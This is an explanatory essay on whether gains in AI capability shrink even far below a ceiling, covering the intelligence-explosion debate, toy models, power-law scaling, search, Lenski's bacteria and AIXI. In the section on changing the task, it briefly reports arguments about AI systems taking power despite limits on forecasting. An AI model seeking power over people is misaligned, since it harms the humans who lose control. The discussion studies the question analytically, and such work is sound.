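# Diminishing returns to capability: why further gains can shrink even when the ceiling is far above current performance

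## What does the argument claim?

In economics, "diminishing returns" means that each extra unit of an input adds less to the result than the unit before it. A second bag of fertiliser, for example, raises a field's yield by less than the first did. In the debate about artificial intelligence (AI), the input is intelligence, or the effort and computing power that go into producing it, and people disagree about how far beyond human abilities more of it would take a machine. Those who appeal to diminishing returns expect a smaller lead over humans than the word "superintelligence" suggests. They argue that an AI, a person or an institution can perform far below the best possible level and still gain little from becoming more capable, because each further step is harder than the last or worth less.

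The argument developed in response to the idea of a runaway "intelligence explosion". In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good called the first "ultraintelligent machine" the last invention people would need to make, since it could design better machines than they could. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) treated this as a question of returns, asking how much intelligence a system gains by investing its intelligence in improving itself. He noted that people often talked about smarter agents producing still smarter ones, but that nobody had modelled the process formally. François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the Keras software library, argued in a 2017 essay that no such explosion would happen, and MIRI published *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* the same year. In *Against the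 singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad still found the growth assumptions behind an intelligence explosion undersupported. Chollet returned to the dispute in March 2026, comparing intelligence to a ball.

Capability is how well a system performs a given kind of task, judged by results. The ceiling is the best performance any system could achieve at that task with the same information and resources, and headroom is how far the best current performance falls below it. The marginal return is what one more unit of an input adds to performance or practical value. A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than humans across nearly all cognitive tasks. Its intelligence advantage is how much more it achieves than a less intelligent agent with the same information and resources.

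The ceiling can be well below perfect performance. Nobody can call a fair coin correctly more than half the time in the long run, so a forecaster who is right half the time is already at the ceiling. The remaining errors are called irreducible error because even the best possible predictor would make them with the information available. More generally, irreducible difficulty is the part of a task's difficulty that greater intelligence alone does not remove.

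### Three claims under one name

People who say that intelligence has diminishing returns may mean that performance is already close to its ceiling. In tic-tac-toe, for example, a careful player can always force a draw, so even a superintelligence playing within the rules could not beat one. If the tasks that matter most were like this, greater intelligence would improve results very little.

People who make this argument may instead mean that the ceiling is far away but each step towards it takes more input than the last. *the three ai pills*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, combines these claims: intelligence may rise only with the logarithm of computing power, so each equal gain requires multiplying computing power by the same factor, but physics leaves room for many more such multiplications. The rising input requirement makes progress slow only if the input grows slowly. If computing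 power grows exponentially, logarithmic returns still produce steady progress.

The claim may also mean that the ceiling is far away but further steps toward it are worth little. In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman expected AI to surpass people at software engineering, hacking and at least parts of scientific discovery, but doubted that the same skill would help as much in running a company or a country. Leaders have to look far ahead, and the further ahead they look, the more uncertain events become and the more skill and data a good forecast takes. In many systems, beyond some horizon, nobody can predict better than a simple rule of thumb, which takes only modest skill to apply. Barak and Edelman concluded that an AI engineer would be much more useful than an AI chief executive. They illustrated the argument with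 a curve they labelled a cartoon, which doesn't show a measured horizon for any real company or state.

Their example also shows how easily the claims can be confused. Barak and Edelman describe a nearby ceiling for long-range forecasting alone. For leadership, the larger task that includes this forecasting, extra analytic skill helps little. Both descriptions are correct, but they apply to different tasks, and an argument that switches between them halfway through can seem stronger than it is.

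Chollet's 2017 essay also claimed that the context in which people use software "puts a hard limit on the maximum potential usefulness of software". *Will AIs Exceed Human Intelligence?* (2026), an essay on the blog Morning Coffee, correctly objects that a limit on usefulness does not show that capability will stop rising. But the objection does not refute the claim about usefulness, since a machine could keep improving in every measurable way in an economy that had little use for the improvement.

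The claims also need different evidence. To show that a ceiling is close, someone has to know or estimate the best possible performance. Records of input and performance can show whether each gain takes more input than the last. Only the results of better performance, such as patients who recover, wars won or money made, can show whether further gains are worth less.

### A walk to a hut

A walk over worsening ground shows the difference between how much effort progress takes and how much it is worth. A hut stands 100 km away, and each kilometre takes 10% longer than the one before. If the first kilometre takes ten minutes, the fiftieth takes nearly 18 hours, and the walker reaches the halfway mark after eight days of walking without rest. The last kilometre would take 87 days.

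A second walker sets out at the same moment and moves twice as fast over any given stretch. When the first has covered 50 km, the second has covered about 57. If *t* is the time for the first kilometre, the time for *n* kilometres is

*T*(*n*) = *t* × (1.1ⁿ − 1) / 0.1

Doubling a walker's speed has the same effect as doubling the time available. Because *T* grows exponentially with distance, each doubling adds only about seven kilometres (log 2 / log 1.1). To reach the hut in those eight days, a walker would have to be 118 times as fast as the first.

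So even though the ceiling is far away, a twofold advantage in speed yields a 14% advantage in distance. Whether 14% is a small advantage depends on what the distance is worth. The table shows each walker's total pay after the eight days, under different rates of pay, as a multiple of the first walker's.

| Speed | Distance | Every kilometre pays the same | Each kilometre pays 10% more than the last | Each kilometre pays 10% less than the last |
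|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 km | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 57 km | 1.14 | 2 | 1.003 |
| 4 | 64 km | 1.29 | 4 | 1.004 |
| 10 | 74 km | 1.48 | 10 | 1.005 |
| 118 | 100 km | 2 | 118 | 1.005 |

When the pay per kilometre rises as fast as the difficulty, returns no longer diminish, and a walker who is twice as fast earns exactly twice as much. If the pay rose by 20% a kilometre, that walker would earn 3.7 times as much. When the pay falls as the ground worsens, the first walker has collected more than 99% of the route's total pay by the halfway mark, and a walker who reaches the hut in the same time earns only half a percent more.

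Now suppose the only money is at the hut, as in a threshold task, where performance earns nothing until it passes a set level. After eight days neither walker has any money, so the extra seven kilometres are worth nothing. But the slower walker needs 2.6 years to finish the route and the faster one needs 1.3. If the offer expires after two years, the faster walker gets the whole prize and the slower one, at kilometre 97, gets nothing.

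Finally, only the order of finish matters in a race. The walker who is twice as fast leads from the start and wins at any distance, however rough the ground. The lead also looks different when measured in time rather than distance, since the slower walker would need another eight days to cover those seven kilometres.

The 10% figure is invented, and the result depends heavily on it. If each kilometre took only 1% longer than the last, the faster walker would have covered 83 km when the slower had covered 50. "It gets harder as you go" is therefore a weak claim unless it specifies how much harder. The example also assumes that the walkers keep to one path and never build a road, get help or learn to walk faster. An intelligent agent might do all of these.

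### Which tasks have headroom?

*Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Katja Grace, 2022) has the fullest list of tasks with and without room above human level. Grace takes the usual case for AI risk seriously but looks for gaps in its argument that superhuman AI would probably cause human extinction. One gap is that an AI can vastly surpass people at a task only if the task leaves room to do so.

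Grace found little headroom where people know what the best performance looks like and can get close to it. Besides tic-tac-toe, which is too simple to leave much room, the examples are solving a Rubik's cube reliably and extracting the energy from fuel. She also found little where people already get most of the value. Most of a fork's value comes from having a handle with prongs on the end, and Grace puts today's forks at 95% of the best they could be. A machine might improve forks more than twice as fast as human designers do and still never make one twice as good. Finally, she found little headroom in tasks so complex that better performance soon becomes intractable, either because they require too much computation or because the system is chaotic, so that tiny measurement errors grow until the forecast is useless. She thought AI probably cannot predict the weather much further ahead than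 people can.

The list of tasks with a lot of headroom begins with contests. The value of a given level of skill in a contest depends on the opponent's level, so a further gain keeps its value as long as the opponent keeps fighting back. But Grace noted that an AI may repeatedly beat people at a zero-sum game without getting more out of it than the human winners used to get. There is also a lot of headroom in tasks where thinking time is the bottleneck and twice the speed is twice as good, and in tasks where there is some reason to believe that the best possible play is radically better than any yet seen. She suggested chess as a possible example of the last kind, since one might estimate a perfect player's rating from theory, though she said she did not know the answer.

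The last group consists of tasks that people do inefficiently. Multiplying long numbers is not intrinsically hard, but people can hold only a few digits in their heads, so someone could perhaps have foreseen before calculators existed that a machine would do it much faster. Grace suspects that much human thought is similarly improvised. For example, she says she seems to use her intuitions about water when she thinks about macroeconomics.

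Her notion of headroom covers more than distance from the ceiling. A better fork would add little value, and each further gain on an intractable computation takes more resources, but she lists both with tic-tac-toe, where the ceiling really is close. This grouping suits her purpose, since any of these limits would keep an AI from pulling far ahead. It is less suited to estimating how far ahead an AI could get, because more computing power might help with a hard computation but would not make a better fork more valuable.

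Grace also sketched a world in which headroom is scarce. People soon learn to resist much better advertisements, and brilliant machine prosecutors face brilliant machine defence lawyers. Science speeds up briefly, until researchers have made the discoveries that had newly become easy. After that, it stays fast only in fields where thinking was the main bottleneck, and medicine is not one of them. She did not predict this. She guessed that there is "a lot" of headroom overall, but warned that "it isn't obvious".

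### The tower and the ball

In posts from March 2026, by contrast, Chollet argued that intelligence itself has a limit and that clever humans are close to it, though not quite there. He objected to people who treat intelligence as unlimited, like height, and talk of a future AI with an IQ of 10,000. "Intelligence is a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound," he wrote. He compared raising it to making a ball rounder rather than a tower taller, because at some point the ball is so nearly spherical that any further improvement is marginal. He granted that machines will have other strengths, such as speed, unlimited working memory and perfect recall, but thought that people can get most of these from external tools.

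Chollet defines intelligence as a ratio, the efficiency with which a system turns experience into models that work in situations it has not met before. A finite body of experience contains a finite amount of information, so there is a limit to how efficiently any system can use it. This part of the argument is sound, and it means intelligence in this sense cannot increase forever, but it does not show how close humans already are to the limit.

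Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #162* (April 2026) reproduces Yudkowsky's reply to Chollet, which recasts the ball comparison in terms of board games. If Chollet were right, real life would be closer to chess than to Go. Yudkowsky says the best humans already play chess near-optimally, and the top machines can give them only "knight odds", starting the game without one knight. In Go, players have thought that a perfect opponent could let the best human place five extra stones on the board and still have an even game. Yudkowsky summarised Chollet as holding that humans are close to maximally intelligent, and called the view silly. Mowshowitz judged the summary accurate and the view "Obvious Nonsense". In the same newsletter Nate Soares, also of MIRI, replied to a different sceptic that AI will have limits but they need not be low, just as physics limits how hot things can get but a supernova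 is still hot enough to kill.

These replies show that the ball analogy assumes a nearby optimum, but not that the optimum is far away. Calling a position silly doesn't measure the distance, and Chollet's posts don't measure it either.

In mid-2026, the economist Noah Smith used his blog, Noahpinion, to defend a narrower version of the idea that a ceiling may be nearby. He suggested that people may have come close to the theoretical maximum at a few things: finding patterns in sparse data, forming judgements, and putting them into words. He remarked that the mathematician Terence Tao sounds superhuman on mathematics, but like a fairly smart normal person on where to have lunch. Perhaps nobody can be much better than that at choosing lunch. But other explanations fit the example just as well. Tao has not spent decades studying restaurants, and even if someone did choose lunch superbly, the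 difference might be too small to notice.

In *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar* (2026), Alex Towell accepts that people learn from very few examples with near-optimal efficiency, but argues that this holds only for the kinds of problems that evolution tested. He relies on the "no free lunch" theorem, which says roughly that no learning method beats the others when averaged over every conceivable problem. The theorem is weak support for his argument because the real world does not present every conceivable problem equally often, and the theorem does not show whether people are bad at the ones that matter.

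Towell's point about tools is better. A notebook can store 500 variables, but its owner can consider only about seven at once, so a pattern that exists only across all 500 stays hidden. AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts proteins' three-dimensional structures, succeeded where people with supercomputers had struggled for decades, and Towell credits this to its handling thousands of interactions at the same time. Smith likewise doubts that a group of people can make up the difference, because conversation limits how much they can share of what each has noticed. Chollet could answer that people built AlphaFold and now use it, which makes it one more external tool. That is a fair answer to the question of whether people equipped with AI fall behind an AI acting alone, but it doesn't show that the unaided human mind is close to the optimum.

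Evolution has been used to argue both for and against a ceiling far above human intelligence. The LessWrong question *Why do People Think Intelligence Will be “Easy”?* argues that humans owe their dominance almost entirely to collective intelligence, so natural selection should have kept raising intelligence until the returns diminished. It therefore questions the confidence that this point lies far above the cleverest people. One reply is that the brain competes with the body's other needs, which a machine does not share. Another LessWrong discussion, *why do people think humans are stupid*, argues that present human intelligence may be close to the minimum needed to build a civilisation, because slightly less intelligent hominids lived for millions of years without building one and humans did so about as soon as they could. I find this the stronger of the two arguments, though it concerns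 where humans started and doesn't establish where the ceiling is.

### What the argument has to show

Intelligence has an upper bound, but that alone doesn't show that a superintelligence would be limited in practice. Anyone who argues that diminishing returns would limit it has to show that difficulty rises steeply from the level of the best humans and their tools. The difficulty also has to rise faster than the inputs grow, because a much faster machine could otherwise overcome it. Returns can also grow before they shrink. *Why do People Think Intelligence Will be “Easy”?* gives the example of accuracy that doubles at each step, from 6.25% to 12.5%, 25% and 50%, so that each gain is larger than the last.

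The argument also requires that further gains be worth little. Rising difficulty leaves an agent with small steps, but small steps can be worth a lot in a contest or just below a threshold. Low value per step is not enough either, because easy steps add up. The argument depends on the value of a step relative to the effort it takes, as the table of walkers shows, and a very steep change in one can make up for a mild change in the other.

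The argument also requires that there be no way around the ceiling. Smith, who takes the nearby ceiling seriously, lists several ways around it that don't require an AI much cleverer than a human in conversation. People can build more data centres and run more AI agents in parallel, whereas the supply of human minds depends on the birth rate. Sensors throughout a factory could let an AI work out the thousands of small tricks that make a production process succeed and that no single employee knows. AI may also learn to exploit patterns too diffuse for any person to grasp, as language models did with grammar and meaning.

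An agent can also change the task. Some sceptics argue that local knowledge matters more than intelligence, and that an AI would lack it. Mowshowitz answers that a capable enough system with enough speed and access could gather that knowledge or make it irrelevant. He responds similarly to the argument that the world is computationally irreducible, meaning that the only way to find out what it will do is to let it run. Irreducibility would defeat a plan that depends on long forecasts, but it would not rule out AI systems taking power, since humans took over the world under the same handicap.

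## How can gains shrink while the ceiling is still far away?

In the example of the walk, a walker's pay depended on how far the walker got and on what each kilometre was worth. The same split works for any task. Let *C* be the input, such as effort or computing power, let *P*(*C*) be the performance it produces, and let *V*(*P*) be the practical value of that performance. Practical value is then *V*(*P*(*C*)), and by the chain rule of calculus the marginal return is

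*V*′(*P*) · *P*′(*C*)

The first factor, *V*′, is how much one more unit of performance is worth, and the second, *P*′, is how much performance one more unit of input adds. A fall in either can make the return small. On the worsening ground, *P*′ fell because each kilometre took longer than the last. For Grace's forks, *V*′ is close to zero because people already get most of a fork's value.

Both factors are slopes at the present position, so neither measures the distance to the ceiling. A hiker on nearly level ground may be a metre below the summit or on a plateau a thousand metres below it.

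Differentiating once more gives the rate at which the marginal return itself changes:

*V*″(*P*) · *P*′(*C*)² + *V*′(*P*) · *P*″(*C*)

When performance gets harder to raise, *P*″ is negative and the second term lowers the return. The first term can outweigh it if *V*″ is positive, meaning that each gain in performance is worth more than the last. This is why the faster walker earned 3.7 times as much when the pay rose by 20% a kilometre and the difficulty by only 10%.

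The split between the two factors also depends on the scale used to measure performance. The AI researcher Toby Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, points out that exponential growth in intelligence becomes linear on a logarithmic scale. A code-breaker who tries every possible key, for example, can test twice as many keys a second with twice as many computers, so returns are constant on that scale. But each extra binary digit in a key doubles the number of possible keys, so doubling the computers adds only one digit to the longest key they can break in a day, and returns on that scale diminish steeply. Changing the scale moves the curvature between *P* and *V*, but the computers can read the same messages either way, so the value of an extra computer doesn't change.

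### A power law with a floor

Many AI systems improve along a curve on which the error falls as a power of the input. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a report from Google DeepMind, describe such power laws as approximate but often predictable; the measured curves for games and language models come later. The general form is

*L* = *E* + *A* · *C*^(−α)

Here *L* is the total error and *E* is the irreducible error, which remains no matter how much input is added. The rest, *A* · *C*^(−α), is the reducible error, and the exponent α sets how fast it falls.

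Suppose α is 0.05 and the reducible error is now 1.0. Doubling the input removes only 3.4% of this error, even though the system is still far from its ceiling. Each tenfold increase in input multiplies the reducible error by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.891, so the first removes 0.109, the second 0.097 and the third 0.086. After all three, the system uses a thousand times the original input and still has 71% of the reducible error left. Halving the error takes about a million times the original input, and cutting it to 0.2 takes about 10¹⁴ times.

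The size of the exponent matters enormously. If α were 0.5 instead of 0.05, the system would reach 0.2 with 25 times the input.

How long this takes depends on how fast the input grows. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it, grows about tenfold a year. They multiply yearly gains of about 1.5 times from better hardware, 2.5 times from larger investment and 3 times from better algorithms, and round the product down. If that pace lasted, the 10¹⁴-fold increase would take 14 years, and each year would remove about 11% of the remaining reducible error. If investment stopped growing, error would fall much more slowly each year, even with the same relationship between compute and error.

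The floor is hard to find from the curve alone. Suppose *E* is also 1.0 in this example, so the total error starts at 2.0 and falls to about 1.71 after a thousandfold increase in input. A second curve with no floor, a starting error of 2.0 and an exponent of 0.023 would also fall to about 1.71, and the two curves would never differ by more than 0.007 over that range. Someone whose measurements were uncertain by half a percent could not tell them apart. After a 10¹⁴-fold increase, the first curve would be at 1.20 and the second at 0.95, which is below the first curve's floor of 1.0.

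### Searching by trial

A power law describes how gains shrink but doesn't explain why. One reason is that improvement often involves search, and once a search has found something good, it rarely finds anything better. The simplest kind of search is to try *n* things at random and keep the best.

The result depends on how quality varies among the things tried. If quality follows a normal distribution, the bell curve that roughly describes people's heights, the expected best rises slowly as more things are tried. A heavy-tailed distribution has many more extreme values. In the heavy-tailed example below, the chance that quality exceeds *x* is 1/*x*², and the lowest possible quality is 1.

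| Number of draws | Expected best, normal distribution (standard deviations above the mean) | Expected best, heavy-tailed distribution (multiples of the smallest draw) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 5.7 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 17.7 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 56 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 177 |

With the normal distribution, each tenfold increase in effort adds less than the one before: 0.97 standard deviations, then 0.73, then 0.61. Going further soon takes far more draws, since only about one in 3.5 million lies more than five standard deviations above the mean, and about one in a billion lies more than six. The searcher's gains shrink even though a normal distribution has no upper limit.

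With the heavy-tailed distribution, the expected best grows roughly as the square root of *n*, so taking a hundred times as many draws makes it about ten times as good. More generally, if the chance of exceeding *x* falls as 1/*x*^*a*, with *a* greater than 1, the expected best grows as *n*^(1/*a*). Each extra draw still adds less on average than the one before it, but each tenfold increase in the number of draws brings a larger gain than the last.

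Whether further search is worthwhile also depends on how much the find is worth. If each further standard deviation in the normal case multiplied practical value by ten, a find at 3.85 would be worth about four times as much as one at 3.24, and the searcher might think the extra 9,000 draws worthwhile.

Random trial is also about the least intelligent way to search, because the searcher learns nothing from earlier draws. Genewein and colleagues observe that simply giving brute-force search more computing power fails in practically every domain beyond toy problems, including chess. Breakthroughs have come from searching more efficiently, for example by using rules of thumb to rule out most possibilities in advance. The table therefore shows how returns diminish for one fixed, unintelligent method, and a cleverer searcher might start on a different curve.

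### Rugged landscapes

Evolution searches slightly better, by altering what already works. Biologists picture this as a walk across a landscape. Each point is a possible genetic sequence, its neighbours are the sequences one mutation away, and its height is its fitness, roughly how well an organism with that sequence reproduces. Natural selection moves a population uphill. If the landscape is rugged, with many separate peaks, the population can get stuck on a low one, where no single mutation leads higher.

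In *Towards a General Theory of Adaptive Walks on Rugged Landscapes*, Kauffman and Levin (1987) worked out how such walks behave, starting with the most rugged case, where each place's height is random and unrelated to its neighbours' heights. For example, a peptide (a short protein) made of 100 amino acids, each of which can be one of 20 types, has 1,900 neighbours that differ from it by one amino acid. A walker who starts at the bottom and moves to the first fitter neighbour found will, on average, climb halfway up the ranking of all peptides. About half of the neighbours there are fitter still. The next step, on average, halves the remaining distance to the top, and the share of fitter neighbours halves too.

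So the walker has to try about twice as many neighbours for each new step, and after about 11 steps there are probably none left to try. By then it has overtaken all but about one in 1,900 of the possible peptides. Progress has stopped, but there are about 10¹³⁰ peptides of this length, so nearly 10¹²⁷ better ones remain. These figures concern only rank. How much better those peptides are depends on how fitness is distributed, as in the two columns of the table above.

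Kauffman and Levin compared this theory with how the immune system refines antibodies during an infection. Mutations alter the part of an antibody that binds to the invader, and the cells whose antibodies bind best multiply fastest. The gene segment for that part has roughly 1,000 variants that differ from it by one mutation. For that number, the theory predicts at most about ten improving steps. Biologists had typically found six to eight mutations, while binding strength rose about a thousandfold. Kauffman and Levin were cautious about the match because nobody had observed most of the intermediate steps and some researchers had counted up to 30 mutations.

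Most real landscapes are smoother than this, since similar designs tend to perform similarly. But a searcher who makes large enough changes doesn't benefit from the smoothness. Kauffman and Levin compared this to moving through the Alps, where a point one metre away has nearly the same altitude but a point 50 kilometres away could be at any altitude. They derived that in searches made of such long jumps, each improvement doubles the wait for the next, on average. A searcher who starts in the middle of the ranking has an even chance of improving with each try, so the first improvement takes about two tries. It leads, on average, halfway from there to the top, which halves the chance of improving again. After *G* tries the searcher has made about log₂ *G* improvements, or about ten in the first thousand tries and twenty in the first million.

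Kauffman and Levin tested the rule on the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities. With 100 cities and random rearrangements of the route, the number of improvements rose in proportion to the logarithm of the number of tries, but only 0.8 times as fast as the rule predicted. This shortfall is expected, because they had simplified the calculation by assuming that every jump lands at its average height, which they knew overestimates the number of improvements.

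They also noticed that their rule resembles a result from the mathematical theory of records. If every try is independent, the tenth has a one in ten chance of being the best so far, and the thousandth has a one in a thousand chance. The expected number of records in *G* tries is therefore 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/*G*, which is roughly the natural logarithm of *G* plus 0.58. For 10,000 tries, that is just under ten records.

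This count is the same for every continuous distribution, whether quality has a strict maximum, follows a bell curve or has a heavy tail. The chance that the latest try is the best so far depends only on how many tries came before it. Records therefore grow rarer at the same rate in all these cases, so the sizes of the records contain some information about the ceiling but their dates alone contain none.

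How quickly progress slows also depends on the search method. In further simulations, Kauffman and Levin kept the problem, and therefore the ceiling, the same but varied how many things the searcher changed at a time. With one change at a time, improvement was fast at first but had almost stopped after about 60 steps. With two or three, it continued and slowed only slightly. Improvement was slower with four changes, and slowest with long jumps. They suggested that a searcher making such large changes loses the advantage of having found a good hill.

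Progress can be slow even on a fitness landscape with a single peak and no traps. *Complexity of evolutionary equilibria in static fitness landscapes* (2013) proves that on some landscapes of this kind, every starting point has a short uphill path to the top, with fewer steps than the organism has genes. A population that takes whichever fitter mutation establishes itself will usually follow a much longer path, whose expected length grows exponentially with the cube root of the number of genes. A searcher who could see the short path would save nearly all of that time. Progress on such a landscape is slow because the steps are poorly chosen, and greater intelligence could improve that choice.

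### Bacteria that keep improving

The most thorough record of slowing improvement is Richard Lenski's long-term evolution experiment, which follows 12 populations of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*, all descended from the same ancestor. Every day, under constant conditions, his team moves one hundredth of each culture into fresh medium with a little glucose, and the bacteria multiply until the glucose runs out, which takes between six and seven generations. Every 500 generations the team freezes a sample of bacteria that it can later revive and grow in competition with their descendants. The team measures fitness as the ratio of the two competitors' growth rates.

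Fitness rose quickly at first and then more and more slowly. In 2013 Michael Wiser and colleagues fitted two formulas to the first 50,000 generations. In both, *w* is fitness relative to the ancestor and *t* is the number of generations:

*w* = 1 + 0.7007 · *t* / (*t* + 4,431)

*w* = (1 + 0.00515 · *t*)^0.095

The first formula has a ceiling, since *w* can never exceed 1.7007, and the second is a power law without one. Both matched the data well, but the power law matched it better. The difference was larger when Wiser and colleagues used only the early data, such as the first 20,000 generations, to predict the rest. The formula with a ceiling consistently predicted too little improvement, while the power law was accurate.

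*Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories* (Lenski, Wiser and colleagues, 2015) then compared both formulas, which were based on data up to generation 50,000, with new measurements at 40,000, 50,000 and 60,000 generations. The team ran more than 1,100 competitions with nine of the populations, leaving out the other three because they no longer suited the standard test.

| Generations | Predicted gain with a ceiling | Predicted gain from the power law | Measured gain |
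|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 to 50,000 | 0.8% | 2.1% | 2.4% |
| 50,000 to 60,000 | 0.5% | 1.7% | 2.7% |
| 40,000 to 60,000 | 1.3% | 3.9% | 5.1% |

The bacteria gained almost four times as much as the formula with a ceiling allowed. They also did somewhat better than the power law predicted, though the statistical evidence for that difference was weak. So the bacteria were not nearly perfect after 20,000 generations, even though their curve was flattening.

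This does not prove that fitness can rise forever, and Lenski and colleagues concluded only that it can do so indefinitely "or at least for a long time". A formula with a much higher ceiling might fit equally well. Even over millions of generations, though, the power law predicts growth rates that some species of bacteria achieve under ideal conditions, so it breaks no known physical limit. The remaining gains can still be small when no limit is visible. The bacteria were already about 1.7 times as fit as their ancestor after 50,000 generations, but according to the power law they need about a million generations to become 2.25 times as fit, which would take more than 400 years at the experiment's pace.

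The cause of the shrinking gains is less certain. One cause is that a helpful mutation tends to help less in an organism that is already fit. *Power law fitness landscapes and their ability to predict fitness* (Passagem-Santos, Zacarias and Perfeito, 2018) found this pattern in a species of yeast, and other biologists had already found it in other species. Another cause is that bacteria with different helpful mutations compete with one another, so many good mutations die out. Wiser and colleagues derived their power law from a model that combined the two causes. But *The impact of macroscopic epistasis on long-term evolutionary dynamics* (2014), which analysed 50,000 generations of the same experiment, found that a slowing fitness curve alone does little to distinguish rival explanations. Even models in which mutations do not affect one another's value can produce such a curve, so its shape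 is weak evidence about its cause, as it is about the ceiling.

Whether fitness appears to level off can also depend on how biologists measure it. In *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments*, Fink and Manhart (2026) compared fitness per generation, the measure Lenski's team uses, with fitness per daily cycle of growth. They constructed a hypothetical population whose fitness soon appears to hit a ceiling on one measure but keeps rising on the other. When they reanalysed the real data, both measures showed the same long-term trend, but at almost every time point they differed on which populations were fittest.

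One of the 12 populations improved in a different way, by evolving the ability to live on citrate. The medium contains citrate for another purpose, and the ancestor could not eat it. None of the other populations has evolved this ability. The population gained access to a new resource rather than continuing the same kind of improvement, much as an agent might get around a limit by changing the task. The experiment is still running. LTEE's *Return of the coli*, a post on its website, reports that the experiment resumed at Michigan State University in September 2025, at 82,000 generations, after several years in Texas.

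### Small steps that add up, and small steps that don't

Shrinking gains like those of the bacteria may or may not add up to a limited total. Walsh gives an example in which they do. If each generation of an AI system improves by only half as much as the one before, he writes, the system will never get beyond doubling its intelligence. Starting from 1, the gains would be 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and the level would approach 2 without passing it.

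Walsh's limit of 2 depends on the size of the first gain, which in his example has to be half the starting level. Gains that halve each time add up to twice the first one. If the first improvement made the system ten times as intelligent, a gain of 9 times the starting level, later improvements would take it towards 19 times that level. Shrinking gains can therefore approach a limit far above the starting level.

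The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on, which gave the expected number of records, has no limit. Its terms shrink towards zero, but slowly enough that the total eventually passes any number. The total passes 10 at the 12,367th term and 20 only after more than 272 million terms.

The two kinds of series differ in how fast their gains shrink. If the *n*th gain is 1/*n*^*p*, the total has a limit when *p* is greater than 1 and none when *p* is 1 or less. Even after thousands of steps, two systems can be at nearly the same level and making ever smaller gains, though only one has a ceiling. With *p* = 1.01, the total after 12,367 steps is 9.6, less than a tenth of its ceiling of about 100.6. With *p* = 1, the total after the same number of steps is 10.0, and it can grow without limit.

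Reinvesting gains may add little if returns are poor enough. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* presents this case as one side of the debate over self-improvement. Yudkowsky supposes that an AI puts *w* units of work into improving itself, gets back only the logarithm of *w*, and then adds those gains to the work it invests. With *w* = 1,000 and natural logarithms, the first round yields 6.908, and all the later rounds together raise that by less than 0.01.

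All these sums count steps, and steps can take different amounts of time. A thousand small gains may take a century in a laboratory or an afternoon on a computer. If the number of completed steps grows exponentially, the harmonic series (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ...) grows steadily with time.

### A ceiling for intelligence itself

Theorists have a formal upper limit for intelligence in general, as opposed to a single task. It is AIXI, an idealised agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, a co-author of *From AGI to ASI*, defined mathematically. AIXI starts by treating every environment a computer could simulate as a possible description of its world. It gives simpler environments a higher probability, rules out or downgrades those that don't match what it observes, and always picks the action with the highest expected reward across the remaining possibilities.

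The measure of intelligence on which AIXI comes top is the Legg-Hutter score, named after Hutter and Shane Legg. For an agent π it is

Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) · *R*(π, μ)

The sum runs over all computable environments μ. *R*(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, and *K*(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it. An environment whose program is one bit longer counts half as much. No agent can score higher than AIXI. AIXI's prediction method also makes the fewest mistakes on average for a given amount of experience, so Chollet's limit on the efficiency of learning is close to a theorem.

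No computer could run AIXI, because it would have to consider infinitely many programs, including some that never finish. Programmers can only approach it from below, with algorithms that improve as they get more computing power. According to Genewein and colleagues, brute-force versions need very rapidly growing computing power for linear gains in intelligence. A version that tries every program up to a given length shows why. Allowing programs one bit longer roughly doubles the work, because there are twice as many strings of 101 bits as of 100, but each new environment gets only half the weight of one whose program is one bit shorter. Such a machine could always improve further with more computing power, but the gains would soon be too small to notice.

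More efficient approximations exist, and Genewein and colleagues suggest that training a very large model to predict text can count as one. Nobody has shown how fast returns diminish for the best possible approximation, which is the rate that matters for real machines.

AIXI is also the best only on average, so it does not set a ceiling for any particular task. A more specialised program may beat it on a given set of tests. Its score covers every computable world, most of which people will never encounter, and the formula does not show where humans stand on it. Limiting the sum to tasks people care about would make the score more relevant, but Genewein and colleagues warn that a strict limit would invalidate many of the proofs that AIXI is optimal.

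## Which difficulties can greater intelligence not remove?

Some tasks are difficult because a crucial fact is missing, and even AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power, could not always work it out. Others require a calculation that may take longer than the age of the universe, which more accurate measurements would not shorten. An experiment may need ten years to run, and a faster computer does little to speed it up. How much greater intelligence helps therefore depends on the source of the difficulty.

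### Missing information and noise

Suppose two diseases are equally common and cause the same symptoms. A doctor who knows only the symptoms will name the right disease half the time, and so will any machine with the same information.

The same holds for numerical predictions. Let *X* be the information a forecaster has, *Y* the number to be predicted and *f*(*X*) the prediction. Let *m*(*X*) be the true average of *Y* over all cases that share the same *X*. Then

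mean of (*Y* − *f*(*X*))² = mean of (*m*(*X*) − *f*(*X*))² + mean of (*Y* − *m*(*X*))²

Expanding the square also produces a cross term, but it averages to zero because, among cases with the same *X*, the deviations of *Y* from *m*(*X*) cancel out. A perfect forecaster chooses *f* = *m*, which makes the middle term zero. The last term, called the irreducible error, does not contain *f*, so no forecaster can change it.

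The ceiling does depend on *X*, however. If the doctor gets a blood test that names the right disease 90% of the time, the ceiling rises from 50% to 90%. A second test of the same quality, with independent errors, leaves it at 90%. Both tests are right in 81% of cases, and they disagree in another 18%, where the doctor has to guess and is right half the time, so the total is still 90%. A third such test breaks the ties and raises the ceiling to 97.2%, but without it no doctor can do better than 90%, however intelligent.

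A doctor can learn from past records how far to trust the test, which brings *f* closer to *m*, but no number of other people's records reveals which disease this patient has. Repeating a noisy measurement does help, but with diminishing returns. If the errors are independent, the error of the average falls with the square root of the number of measurements, so halving it takes four times as many measurements and dividing it by ten takes a hundred times as many. Averaging doesn't reduce an error that affects every reading in the same way.

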